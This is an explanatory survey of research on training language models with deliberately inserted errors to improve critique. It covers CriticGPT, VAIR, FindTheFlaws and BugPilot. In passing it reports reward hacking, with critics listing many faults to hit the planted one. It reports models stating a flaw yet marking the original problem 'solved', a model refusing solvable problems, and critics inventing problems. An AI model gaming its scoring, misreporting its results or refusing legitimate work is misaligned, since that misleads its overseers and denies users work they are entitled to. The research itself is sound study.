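# Deliberately flawed arguments as training material for language models: do they improve critique and error detection?

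## What flawed examples are meant to teach, and how to tell whether they do

Developers train large language models mostly on reasoning they believe is correct. Some also add reasoning with a deliberate mistake, such as a working program with a bug inserted, a solved equation with one wrong step, or an argument whose conclusion no longer follows. They hope that training on both kinds will make a model better at finding mistakes and explaining them. Models now write more code, mathematics and scientific prose than people can check by hand, so other models do much of the checking.

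Inserted errors are appealing mostly because whoever inserts one knows where it is and what is wrong with it. With a natural error, one that a person or a model made unintentionally, nobody knows this until someone finds it, and in a hard subject that takes an expert. But inserted errors are only a stand-in for natural ones, which are the errors people need help finding. The important question is whether practice on inserted errors transfers to errors and subjects that were not in the model's training data.

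### One argument in two versions

Take this argument:

> A clinic gave a new drug to 200 of its 400 flu patients, picked by lottery. Those 200 recovered two days sooner than the rest, on average. So the drug probably speeds recovery.

The conclusion no longer follows if "200 of them, picked by lottery" becomes "the 200 who asked for it". Patients who ask for a new drug may be younger, or quicker to see a doctor, and might have recovered sooner anyway.

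A model trained only on the sound version learns what a good argument looks like, but not why it is good. The text has two equal groups, a number, a cautious "probably" and a medical subject, and any of these could seem to be what makes the argument good. The flawed version keeps them all and changes only how patients got into each group, so that must be what supports the conclusion in the sound version. A sound and a flawed version used together in this way form a contrastive pair.

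Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, built 1,858 such pairs from published machine learning papers. A language model first plans a flaw in the design of an experiment, then edits the description to include it. The median description runs to about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2% of them. The pairs are a test, and the researchers ask that nobody train on them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 picked the sound design, whichever of the two came first, in 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. (The test leaves out pairs that a panel of models found easy, and human reviewers judged only about 86% of the flaws to be real, so some of the misses are arguable.)

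A critic usually has only one text to judge, without a sound version to compare it with, so being able to pick the sound design from a pair is not enough for criticism. When the researchers had models score each design separately, every model did worse than when it compared the two directly, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 gave the sound design the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

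From a single pair, such as the flu example, a model could also learn merely that the word "lottery" signals a good argument. To prevent this, it would need other pairs, including some where there is a lottery but the argument still fails, for example because half the winners never took the drug.

### What the training is for, and how it works

People use flawed examples to teach models at least three skills, which are easy to confuse. The first is finding and explaining errors in someone else's text. A model that does this in words is called a critic, while a model that only outputs a score for how likely the text is to be correct is called a verifier. The second is recovering from errors in its own reasoning. The model has to notice a wrong step in its chain of thought (the step-by-step working it writes before an answer) and backtrack. The third is writing better arguments in the first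 place.

A model can improve at one of these without improving at the others. For instance, models in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) learned to correct errors that researchers had inserted but not the ones they made themselves. A model could also become excellent at reviewing clinical trials while still proposing bad ones.

There are three common ways to do the training.

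Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts. For the flu argument, the input would be the flawed version, and the target would be a critique pointing out that patients who asked for the drug may have differed from those who didn't. The model imitates the target's tone and length as well as its insight.

Preference training takes two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes that one more probable relative to the other. It trains the model to write sound arguments if the two responses are a sound and a flawed argument, and to critique arguments if they are a good and a bad critique of the flawed one.

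In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. Inserted errors make critiques easy to score, because the judge only has to check whether the critique mentions the inserted error. But they also make reward hacking easy, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task well. For example, a critique that lists twenty possible faults will often include the inserted one.

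### Recall and precision

Suppose a critic reads 100 solutions, of which 40 are flawed. It objects to 50 of the 100, and 30 of those 50 are flawed. Its recall, the share of flawed solutions it catches, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its precision, the share of its objections that are correct, is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

A critic that objects to all 100 solutions catches all 40 flawed ones, so its recall is 100%. Its precision is 40%, the same as the share of solutions that are flawed, so its objections don't help the reader tell flawed solutions from sound ones.

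Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose the first critic reviews 1,000 solutions, still with only 40 flawed, and behaves as before. It catches 30 of the flawed solutions and raises 320 false alarms by objecting to a third of the 960 sound ones, so its precision drops from 60% to under 9%. This matters for contrastive pairs because half the texts in them are flawed. A tendency to object that seems harmless on such pairs may make a critic useless on mostly correct work.

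One remedy is to measure accuracy on sound and flawed texts separately, then combine the two so that a critic must do well on both to score well. *FAPO* (2025), a paper on training models with a critic's help, uses the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two accuracies divided by their sum. The critic that objects to everything is right on 100% of flawed solutions and 0% of sound ones, so it scores zero. The first critic, with 75% on flawed solutions and 67% on sound ones, scores about 71%.

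So far, a flawed solution has counted as caught if the critic objects to it for any reason. Under a stricter count, the critic must also name the actual error.

### How a model could pass on inserted errors and fail elsewhere

The model might learn to spot traces left by inserting the flaw. An edited sentence may be a little more specific than its neighbors, or the model that wrote the flaws may have verbal habits. Ebadian and colleagues screened their pairs for such giveaways but still warn that a model trained on them could pick up "surface cues" from the way they were made. Removing the cues is one way to test for this. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) did so in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* because they worried that graders were recognizing the style of Gemini 3 Flash, the Google model that had written their wrong solutions. They had it write 240 new wrong solutions in the style of the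 original correct ones. Five models still caught between 89% and nearly 100% of them, so recognizing the style explained little of the graders' success.

The inserted errors might also be of the wrong kinds. Someone who plants bugs in code, or writes arguments to fit a list of textbook fallacies, produces the mistakes that come to mind, and these may not be the ones that models make. Omissions are a likely gap, and a critic trained only on altered sentences would get no practice at noticing that something is missing. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes an automated checker that caught 86% to 91% of planted flaws when the text contained a flawed statement, but only 45% when the flaw was an omission.

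Or the model might learn to object more, since objecting is always right if every training example has a flaw. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each in a solvable and a physically impossible version. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b turned down 10 of the impossible problems and 14 of the solvable ones, each time citing only the difficulty of working by hand. If the test had included only the impossible versions, those 10 refusals would have counted as flaws found.

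### Are models bad at this to begin with?

Language models often accept bad reasoning when the final answer is right, though the newest models do so much less. A grader can save effort by solving the problem and passing any solution with the right answer. This shortcut fails on VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), a dataset Sun and colleagues built from 1,001 solutions that reach the right answer to a school or competition mathematics problem by bad reasoning. The researchers created the flaws in four ways: they deleted a premise from the question, so that the solution relies on an invented fact; they shuffled the steps; they deleted an essential step; or they had a model write a circular solution that asserts the answer in grand language.

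In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The altered solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the distance between stops as 25 miles, with the step that subtracts 15 removed. DeepSeek R1's output identified the missing step but treated it as acceptable, on the ground that the student must have used the 15 miles "internally".

The researchers tested nine reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. All nine solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but their grading of the flawed solutions varied widely. OpenAI's o1 withheld full marks from only 25.2% of them, a drop of up to 73 points from solving to grading. The rate was 51.6% for GPT 5, about 54% for DeepSeek R1, about 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, the highest of the nine. GPT 5.4, GPT 6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6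 and Claude Opus 4.7 fell between DeepSeek R1 and Gemini. When both the answer and the reasoning were wrong, every model caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions.

That contrast suggests that the right answer itself sways the verdict, and an experiment on four open-weight models supports this. The researchers took flawed solutions that each model had accepted and replaced the model's internal representation of the final answer with that of a wrong number. The written reasoning stayed the same, but the verdict flipped in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

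Verifiers also performed poorly. Four of them, including three trained specifically to check solutions step by step, judged between 42% and 68% of the VAIR solutions correctly. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training labels are the cause. Developers often label a step by having a model repeatedly finish the solution from there and counting how often it reaches the right answer. If a strong model corrects an error as it continues, the bad step gets a good label. If they are right, this favors inserted errors, because their labels do not depend on how the solution ends.

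Failure to notice errors may explain only part of the gap between solving problems and grading solutions. The researchers also tested 195 people, who solved 80.8% of problems and graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly, a much smaller drop than the models showed. But the people got only the easier, school-level problems, and they too were close to chance when a step was missing. The grading instructions list "logical leaps" as a fault and include an example of shuffled steps, but none of their six examples shows a skipped step. Some graders may therefore have noticed the missing step and thought it too small to matter. That explanation works less well for the shuffled solutions, which many models also marked correct.

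Even strong models can notice a flaw without reporting it in their verdict. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 gave 90 replies to Yang and Wang's impossible problems, and 12 of those replies failed to reject the problem. In 11 of the 12, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem, and marked the original as "solved". GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5.5 rejected all 30. So when training raises a critic's score, it may have taught the model to detect more flaws, or only to report flaws it could already detect.

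Those tests use planted flaws, and mostly measure only whether a model can tell that something is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects five datasets in which experts marked what the error was. They cover medical questions (Adversarial MedQA), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond Plus), mathematics (Modified TheoremQA), arguments about whether a program is correct (Python650), and law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban (CELS). The models tested were GPT-4o, o3-mini, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The newest of these dates from May 2025, so current models probably do better.

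The table gives the best model's result on each subject. The first score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here measures how well the model accepts sound solutions, not how well it catches flawed ones. A model that accepts everything can still get a high F1, so the middle column shows the F1 such a model would get, given the number of sound and flawed items. The last column is the share of flawed items in which the model named the same error as the expert.

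| Subject | Telling sound from flawed (F1) | F1 for accepting everything | Naming the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.44 | 80% |
| Graduate science | 0.80 | 0.67 | 69% |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 0.67 | 87% |
| Arguments about code | 0.97 | 0.51 | 77% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.55 | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.81 | 82% |

Models are weakest at graduate science. In that area, GPT-4o distinguished sound solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it was worse at naming the error. Having a correct solution for comparison helps. When Recchia and colleagues gave o3 a correct solution along with the flawed one, labeled as flawed, o3 named the expert's error 78.5% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model without that help.

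The lowest score in the collection comes from arguments about code that, as in VAIR, reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The best model named the error the expert had identified only 40% of the time. A human expert managed 26%, so part of the difficulty is that programmers do not agree on what the error is.

The datasets also differ in where their errors came from. Models made all the errors in the medical set on their own, while experts deliberately wrote the flawed solutions in the graduate science set. The best model identified more of the medical errors, but the sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of planting errors.

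## CriticGPT: a code reviewer trained on bugs that people inserted

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) was a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in short Python programs. People had inserted bugs into many of its training programs, and OpenAI then tested it on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. This was an early test of whether training on inserted errors helps a model find natural ones. Models now review code far better, so CriticGPT's scores are only of historical interest, as are those of the 2022 experiment it grew out of.

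### Summaries written to mislead

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), also at OpenAI, trained models to answer questions about a short text, such as a story or a news article, and to criticize such answers. They used supervised fine-tuning on critiques written by paid labelers. The labelers had mostly criticized answers from models, so the critic learned mainly from natural errors. The researchers used summaries with inserted errors to test whether the critiques helped people.

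That is hard to measure with natural errors. A reader who sees eight critiques of a summary will probably report more faults than one who sees none, but some of the extra faults may be false complaints that the reader believed. Telling the difference requires knowing what is wrong with the summary, so the researchers had labelers write two answers to the same question, one honest and one misleading. The misleading answer had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that would take readers a long time to notice. Some misleading answers contradicted a detail of the text, and others left out something important. The labelers also recorded the intended flaw in each.

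One question asked what happened to a character called Yafa in the winter of 1990. In the story, Israeli soldiers came to take Yafa's father, but the misleading answer said they came to take Yafa's mother. The wrong answer looks plausible, so a reader can catch the error only by checking the story. One of the model's critiques pointed out that the soldiers took the father.

Other labelers then looked for flaws, some with eight of the model's critiques and some without. Those with critiques found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without (each figure has a standard error of 5 points). The people who had written the misleading answers judged 71% of the flaws reported with critiques to be real, and 73% of those reported without them, so the critiques had not simply made labelers more gullible. With critiques, the average number of real flaws reported per answer rose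 from 0.62 to 0.96, and labelers took about as long either way.

A former colleague of the team, writing on the Alignment Forum in *ai written critiques help humans notice flaws*, thought this was the cleanest evaluation in the paper but found the overall benefit to people small. Even with help, readers missed more than half of the intended flaws. The task was also fairly easy, taking people about ten minutes at most, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the benefit might not carry over to harder tasks.

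The researchers also used the pairs of honest and misleading answers to compare two ways for a model to pick the honest one. It could rely on its own yes-or-no judgment of whether each answer had a flaw, or on how convincing a critique it could write of each. The yes-or-no judgment worked better, however many critiques the model could choose from. Models seemed to detect flaws that their critiques did not describe, and in a related test on summaries this gap was no smaller for larger models. But a yes-or-no judgment can also rest on clues unrelated to the flaw. The researchers note that a model might recognize a labeler's writing style and guess that this labeler's answers tend to be bad.

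### From an inserted bug to a trained critic

Developers trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared its answers, and developers trained a reward model to predict their ratings, which they then used to score answers during reinforcement learning. If the raters overlook a bug, this training rewards buggy code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic to help raters find bugs, also using RLHF.

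They started from real requests to ChatGPT and kept the answers that were at least half Python. The training then went as follows.

1. A contractor edits an answer to put in a subtle bug.
2. The contractor writes an explanation of the bug, worded as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the edited code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
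4. The same contractor compares four critiques of the edited code, three from models and one made from their own explanation. They rate each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it raised a false or trivial one, and how good it was overall.
5. The researchers train a reward model to predict the overall ratings.
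6. They train the critic by RL on the reward model's scores.

In the paper's example, the original program needs a list of *n* separate empty lists. The contractor changes the code to `[[]] * n`, which makes only one inner list and puts it in all *n* places. The new code looks like shorthand for the original, and its result also prints as *n* empty lists. But if a program used it to keep a list of orders for each of three customers, an order added for the first customer would also appear under the other two. The program wouldn't crash or give a warning, and a test with a single customer would pass. To catch the bug, a reviewer has to know how Python copies lists and notice that the program later changes them.

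The check in step 3 pushed contractors toward bugs like this one. The researchers did not enforce it strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both themselves and the critics to find. They also replaced the critic twice during the months of data collection, so contractors had to get bugs past ChatGPT at first and an early CriticGPT later. Without such a check, inserted bugs can be too easy to be useful. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a model inserted the bugs, which were mostly simple arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables, and a critic trained on them became less accurate as the training data grew.

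The critic's reward is a prediction of how a person who knows about the inserted bug would rate the whole critique, so the critic is not rewarded directly for mentioning the bug. This gives some protection against reward hacking by listing many possible faults, because the contractors were told to prefer critiques that were accurate and concise as well as thorough. A critic could also gain by pointing out a real problem that the contractor had not inserted.

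The critic learns from comparisons between better and worse critiques of the same program. It is not shown the original and edited programs side by side, as it would be with contrastive pairs.

McAleese and colleagues say the large majority of their training data came from inserted bugs, but dividing their token totals by the average lengths gives a more even split of about 7,300 programs with inserted bugs and 5,700 unmodified ones. Raters had no known bug to refer to in the unmodified programs, though some surely contained natural bugs.

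The finished system also searches for a good critique each time it reviews a program. In the first round, the critic writes four critiques, each quoting a piece of the code and commenting on it. In each of the next three rounds, the reward model picks the best two and the critic extends each in four ways with another quotation and comment. Of the 28 critiques this produces, the system returns the one with the highest total of reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage quoted. A larger bonus favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also make more false claims, so developers can trade precision for recall without retraining the critic. The researchers also tested the critic without the search, and the two versions differ in what they miss.

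### What a known bug adds

If two critiques of a program describe different problems, a rater who doesn't know what is wrong has to investigate both and may end up preferring the one that sounds more confident. A rater who inserted the `[[]] * n` bug can see at once which critique describes it.

The contractors who rated the critiques agreed with each other much more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it was thorough or contained a trivial complaint. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code came straight from ChatGPT's low-rated answers and had no bug description. They agreed more when the code had an inserted bug and a description of it.

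In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a 2025 talk about a later OpenAI code reviewer, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a review comment on someone else's code was correct. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, had several times dismissed a comment on familiar code, then found after an hour of investigating that it was right.

McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unmodified code to see how much the inserted bugs mattered. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that the raters' disagreements led to a poor reward model and therefore to poor critics.

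This is the paper's most direct evidence that inserted bugs improve training, but it is limited. GPT-4 scored these critics in place of people, and the researchers give no figures. Leaving out the inserted bugs also removed more than half of the programs, unless the researchers replaced them. It deprived the raters of a reference and the critic of practice on hard bugs. Natural bugs can also come with a reference if someone has already found and described them. Training a critic on such bugs would have shown whether it matters that a bug is inserted, or only that the rater knows about it, but the researchers report no such critic.

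They did make another comparison, using human ratings. ChatGPT had much more training than CriticGPT, so they trained a version of it on ordinary ChatGPT data, with about as much training as the critic. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search had higher precision and recall than this version. So training on critiques, mostly of code with inserted bugs, improved code review more than a similar amount of general training. But this is little evidence about whether training on natural bugs would have worked as well.

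### Could the edits give themselves away?

McAleese and colleagues checked whether the inserted bugs left obvious traces by training separate models, called discriminators, to predict whether somebody had tampered with a program. Like a verifier, each discriminator gave only a score. Small discriminators did little better than guessing, but performance improved steadily with size.

The failure of the small models rules out crude giveaways, such as odd formatting around every bug. The success of the large ones is harder to interpret, because they might understand the bugs better or pick up subtler traces of editing. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they were not relying only on the clues that the discriminator used. A critique also has to point out the bug, so a vague sense that the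 code looks edited would not have been enough.

Saunders and colleagues had found that a model's yes-or-no judgments seemed to reflect knowledge that its critiques left out. In the CriticGPT experiment, by contrast, the critics found many bugs that the discriminator missed, even though the researchers had trained the discriminator on a large amount of additional good and bad code. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not a good enough way to measure a model's knowledge.

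### Results on natural errors

CriticGPT clearly outdid the contractors it was meant to help when reviewing code with inserted bugs. Contractors preferred critiques from models to those by other contractors more than 80% of the time, and both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. These contractors had rated ChatGPT's answers in its actual training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The researchers attributed the contractors' lower scores mainly to writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

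The natural bugs came from programs written by ChatGPT in which a rater had already found a clear problem. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often contractors preferred the one named first | 69% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CriticGPT and a person | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% |
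| A person helped by CriticGPT and a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% |

The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide as these, but they would still lie above 50%. So the advantage over people transferred to natural bugs, though it was much smaller than on inserted ones.

Raters can prefer a critique for reasons other than the number of bugs it finds. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that they preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT partly because it made fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer problems, so some of what transferred was restraint. But CriticGPT with the search was also more thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs, so restraint can't account for the whole result.

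The choice of bugs probably inflated everyone's scores, because every natural bug in the test was one that a rater had already caught. A critic is most needed for the bugs that raters miss. A recent benchmark gives some idea of how much this can matter. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best review agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before adding the code to a project, but only 64.2% of those that people had found afterward.

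One test of CriticGPT covered errors that raters had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran the version without the search on a large number of ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

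The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that the critic quadrupled the number of errors found. If the critic had objected to a quarter of the answers, contractors would have confirmed problems in a quarter of 24%, or 6%, of all the answers, the same share as without critiques. The researchers don't report how often the critic objected. The result does suggest that its objections point reviewers toward answers that are worse than average, even outside code. It is uncertain how much worse those answers are, because a reviewer who has just read a critique may be too ready to believe it. OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after reading about problems that a critic invented.

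### What CriticGPT missed and what it made up

Contractors succeeded in inserting bugs that were hard to find. These bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones, and human reviewers were less likely to write a thorough critique of them. The inserted bugs also differed in kind, which could limit how well practice on them prepared the critic for easier, natural bugs. The researchers found that the critic without the search had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

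This is what one would expect from the reward. If contractors seldom insert a certain kind of bug, a critic seldom gains anything by mentioning it and risks a lower rating for an unnecessary complaint, so training teaches it not to mention such bugs. On natural bugs, this version's complaints were more often correct than ordinary ChatGPT's, but it could be less thorough. The researchers' explanation is that it was more cautious and had received less training.

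The search made up for this by forcing the critic to comment on more passages, and it improved results on both inserted and natural bugs. The finished CriticGPT's thoroughness on natural bugs therefore came partly from making it comment more, not only from training on inserted bugs. As another remedy, McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, since these may be closer to the bugs that models make by accident.

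Longer critiques also tend to contain more false claims. Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT invented problems and made trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but the researchers still call its rate quite high. When people worked with CriticGPT, the rate fell between CriticGPT's own and that of people working alone. They often deleted its comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own.

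One published critique caught a real bug but also exaggerated other problems. A user asked ChatGPT for a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged this as unsafe because someone could give another folder a similar name. A file in "/safedir-old", for example, would pass the check. The bug occurred naturally, and it is serious if the function is meant to keep intruders out. But CriticGPT also warned that opening the file only for reading might "create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions", although nobody had asked for a function that could write to files. The researchers agree that it overstated the other issues.

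The hardest evaluation used problems from programming competitions, where automatic tests show whether a solution works. ChatGPT rarely solved the difficult problems, so the researchers had it try many times until they had both a working and a failing solution to each. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was which, without running the code. Giving them a critique of each solution made no significant difference, and the critics mostly failed to spot the bugs.

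These bugs were natural, and automatic tests had found them without a human having to notice them first. The failure is therefore more worrying than the good results on bugs that raters had already caught are reassuring. But the test used an early critic without the search, and only one critique per solution. McAleese and colleagues think the comparison was uneven, because finding a working solution had taken a lot of computation and writing a critique took very little. They did not test whether a critic with more computation would have done better.

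### From CriticGPT to everyday code review

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was starting to bring similar models into its rating process. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) later wrote that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT saw one short answer at a time, while the reviewer they describe, part of OpenAI's Codex coding system, can read a whole project and run its code. Both abilities matter for finding natural bugs, which may depend on a file the programmer never opened. They found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when given this access, and that further training on code review improved it again. They do not mention inserted bugs in that training, so its success isn't evidence that training on inserted bugs works.

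They also chose to give up some recall for precision, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. By their reasoning, a comment is worth making if

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is greater than zero. Suppose that fixing a real bug now saves 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct is then worth 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At 30%, it is worth 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. When raters are checking code that will go into training, a missed bug may cost much more than a few wasted minutes, and a less certain comment can be worth making.

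Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. This is a rough measure of precision, since people sometimes ignore good advice or follow bad advice. It also doesn't count the bugs that the reviewer missed. The rate was 53% for code that people wrote and 46% for code that Codex wrote by itself.

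## Errors made on purpose compared with errors made by accident

OpenAI's critic models did worse when trained without inserted bugs, but the researchers did not test training on natural bugs that someone had already found and described. If natural bugs work as well as inserted ones, developers could collect the mistakes models already make instead of inserting bugs.

Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *BugPilot*. They had one coding agent produce bugs both on purpose and by accident, then trained models on each kind. They measured how well the models repaired bugs, which is a different skill from finding or explaining them.

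### Breaking a program on purpose and by accident

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent in 128 Python projects, where it could edit files and run commands. To get deliberate bugs, they told it to make a subtle change that broke an existing test and that a programmer could not find just by reading the code. To get accidental bugs, they told it to think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything. If an existing test then failed, the agent had introduced a bug by accident. If every test passed, they had the agent keep changing the code until one failed.

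The researchers first trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to imitate 5,621 successful repairs by Claude Sonnet 4. The repaired bugs came from two older collections, R2E-Gym, whose bugs were made by undoing programmers' changes to real projects, and SWE-Smith, whose bugs were inserted. The researchers then continued the training with about 1,200 repairs of bugs from a single source. Each model attempted every problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from GitHub, three times.

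| Source of the extra bugs | Average share solved | Solved in all three attempts | Solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 49.9% | 37.0% | 63.8% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% | 36.6% | 63.6% |
| SWE-Smith | 50.5% | 36.6% | 64.6% |
| The agent, on purpose | 49.9% | 33.0% | 65.0% |
| The agent, by accident | 51.9% | 39.4% | 64.4% |

Training on the accidental bugs added two points to the average score, or about 10 problems out of 500, while training on the deliberate ones added nothing. The gain came from solving the same problems more reliably, since all five models solved a similar number at least once. This small lead may depend on the model. When the researchers gave the smaller Qwen3-14B the same extra training on accidental bugs, its score fell from 41.1% to 40.4%, though reinforcement learning on those bugs raised it to 42.2%.

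It's also hard to say why the accidental bugs were better. They were harder to fix, with Claude Sonnet 4 fixing 41.4% of them compared with 54.6% of the deliberate ones. They also came from much larger changes. Adding a feature changed 4.2 files on average and made the code about 416 lines longer, while a deliberate bug changed 1.3 files and added 12 lines. The deliberate bugs were closer in size to the real problems in the test, which involved 1.2 files and about 6 lines.

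The accidental bugs had a more realistic mix of types. Most of the deliberate ones were errors in tracking a program's state or copying data, much like the `[[]] * n` bug from CriticGPT's training. But the agent's instructions had suggested several bugs of this sort, which may explain the narrow range. A broader list of suggestions might have produced better deliberate bugs.

In all of these tests, the model starts with a report of what is going wrong and has to fix the problem. It never has to decide whether a program contains a bug, so the scores don't measure false alarms.

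*OS-Oracle* (2025) did measure critique, and it found the opposite. It trained critics to judge actions in graphical computer interfaces, and a critic trained on synthetic wrong actions clearly beat one trained on wrong actions that GPT-4o had picked out. One possible reason is that GPT-4o mislabeled some of the actions. Natural errors are useful in training only if they are labeled correctly, and a model that labels them will make some mistakes.

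### What happened to older bug detectors

Before language models could write useful critiques, researchers trained smaller models to point to a bug and suggest a replacement. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) describes BugLab, which trains two models together. The selector makes a small change to a Python function, such as swapping two arguments or using the wrong variable, and the detector has to find the change and undo it. Training pushes the selector toward changes that the detector misses.

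The best detector got 70% of cases right when the bugs were inserted at random, but it found and repaired only 26% of 2,374 real bugs. Training on harder bugs chosen by a selector, instead of random ones, raised the score on real bugs from 21.2% to 24.2% and barely changed the score on random bugs, which went from 69.4% to 69.6%.

Still, when the researchers ran the detector on popular Python packages and inspected 1,000 of its warnings, only 19 were real bugs. They describe the selector's bugs as "hard to find, but not necessarily realistic". The selector swapped function arguments about twice as often as real programmers do, and some of its changes did not introduce bugs. For example, Python's `find` function returns −1 when it doesn't find the text and never returns anything lower, so changing `== -1` to `<= -1` makes no difference. The selector treated this change as a bug, and the detector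 learned to flag it.

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, investigated why detectors trained on inserted bugs fail on real code. Their detector was nearly perfect on a test made the same way as its training data. When they replaced the test's inserted bugs with real ones from GitHub, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. They then added enough correct code to make bugs about as rare as in real projects, and precision fell to 3%. The detector missed many real bugs because they differed from the inserted ones, and it raised so many false alarms mostly because bugs were more common in its training data than in real projects.

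To address this, they trained the detector in two phases, first on about 150,000 functions, each paired with a copy containing an inserted bug, and then on several hundred real bugs among tens of thousands of sound functions. They compared this approach with several alternatives on real bugs occurring at a realistic frequency.

| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
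| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First phase only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Second phase only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both, with inserted bugs in the second | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Both, with real bugs in the second | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the bugs in the second phase were inserted or real. With real bugs, precision nearly doubled for both types of bug, and recall on wrong operators rose from 6% to 44%. I think this is better evidence for natural errors than BugPilot's two points, because it measures detection and keeps the number of bugs the same.

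But the real bugs were not enough by themselves. Without the first phase, the detector for wrong variables classified every function as correct. Mixing both kinds of bugs in a single phase also worked badly, because the inserted bugs far outnumbered the real ones. The detector seems to have needed a lot of training on inserted bugs before it could learn from a few hundred real examples.

He and colleagues had chosen real bugs that their insertion rules could have produced, so the two sets contained the same types of mistake. The sets still differed in subtler ways, such as where in the code the mistakes tended to occur. This suggests that covering the right types of error is not enough. The later experiments in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* suggest the same, since the inserted errors included at least 95% of the errors the models made naturally.

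The study also tested the value of contrastive pairs. During the first phase, an extra term in the training objective penalized the detector for representing a sound function and its flawed copy similarly, as measured by cosine similarity. The penalty helped a little, even on natural errors. Without it, precision on real bugs fell from 64.8% to 60.0% for wrong variables and from 52.3% to 48.0% for wrong operators, while recall hardly changed.

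### Random digits and a weaker model's mistakes

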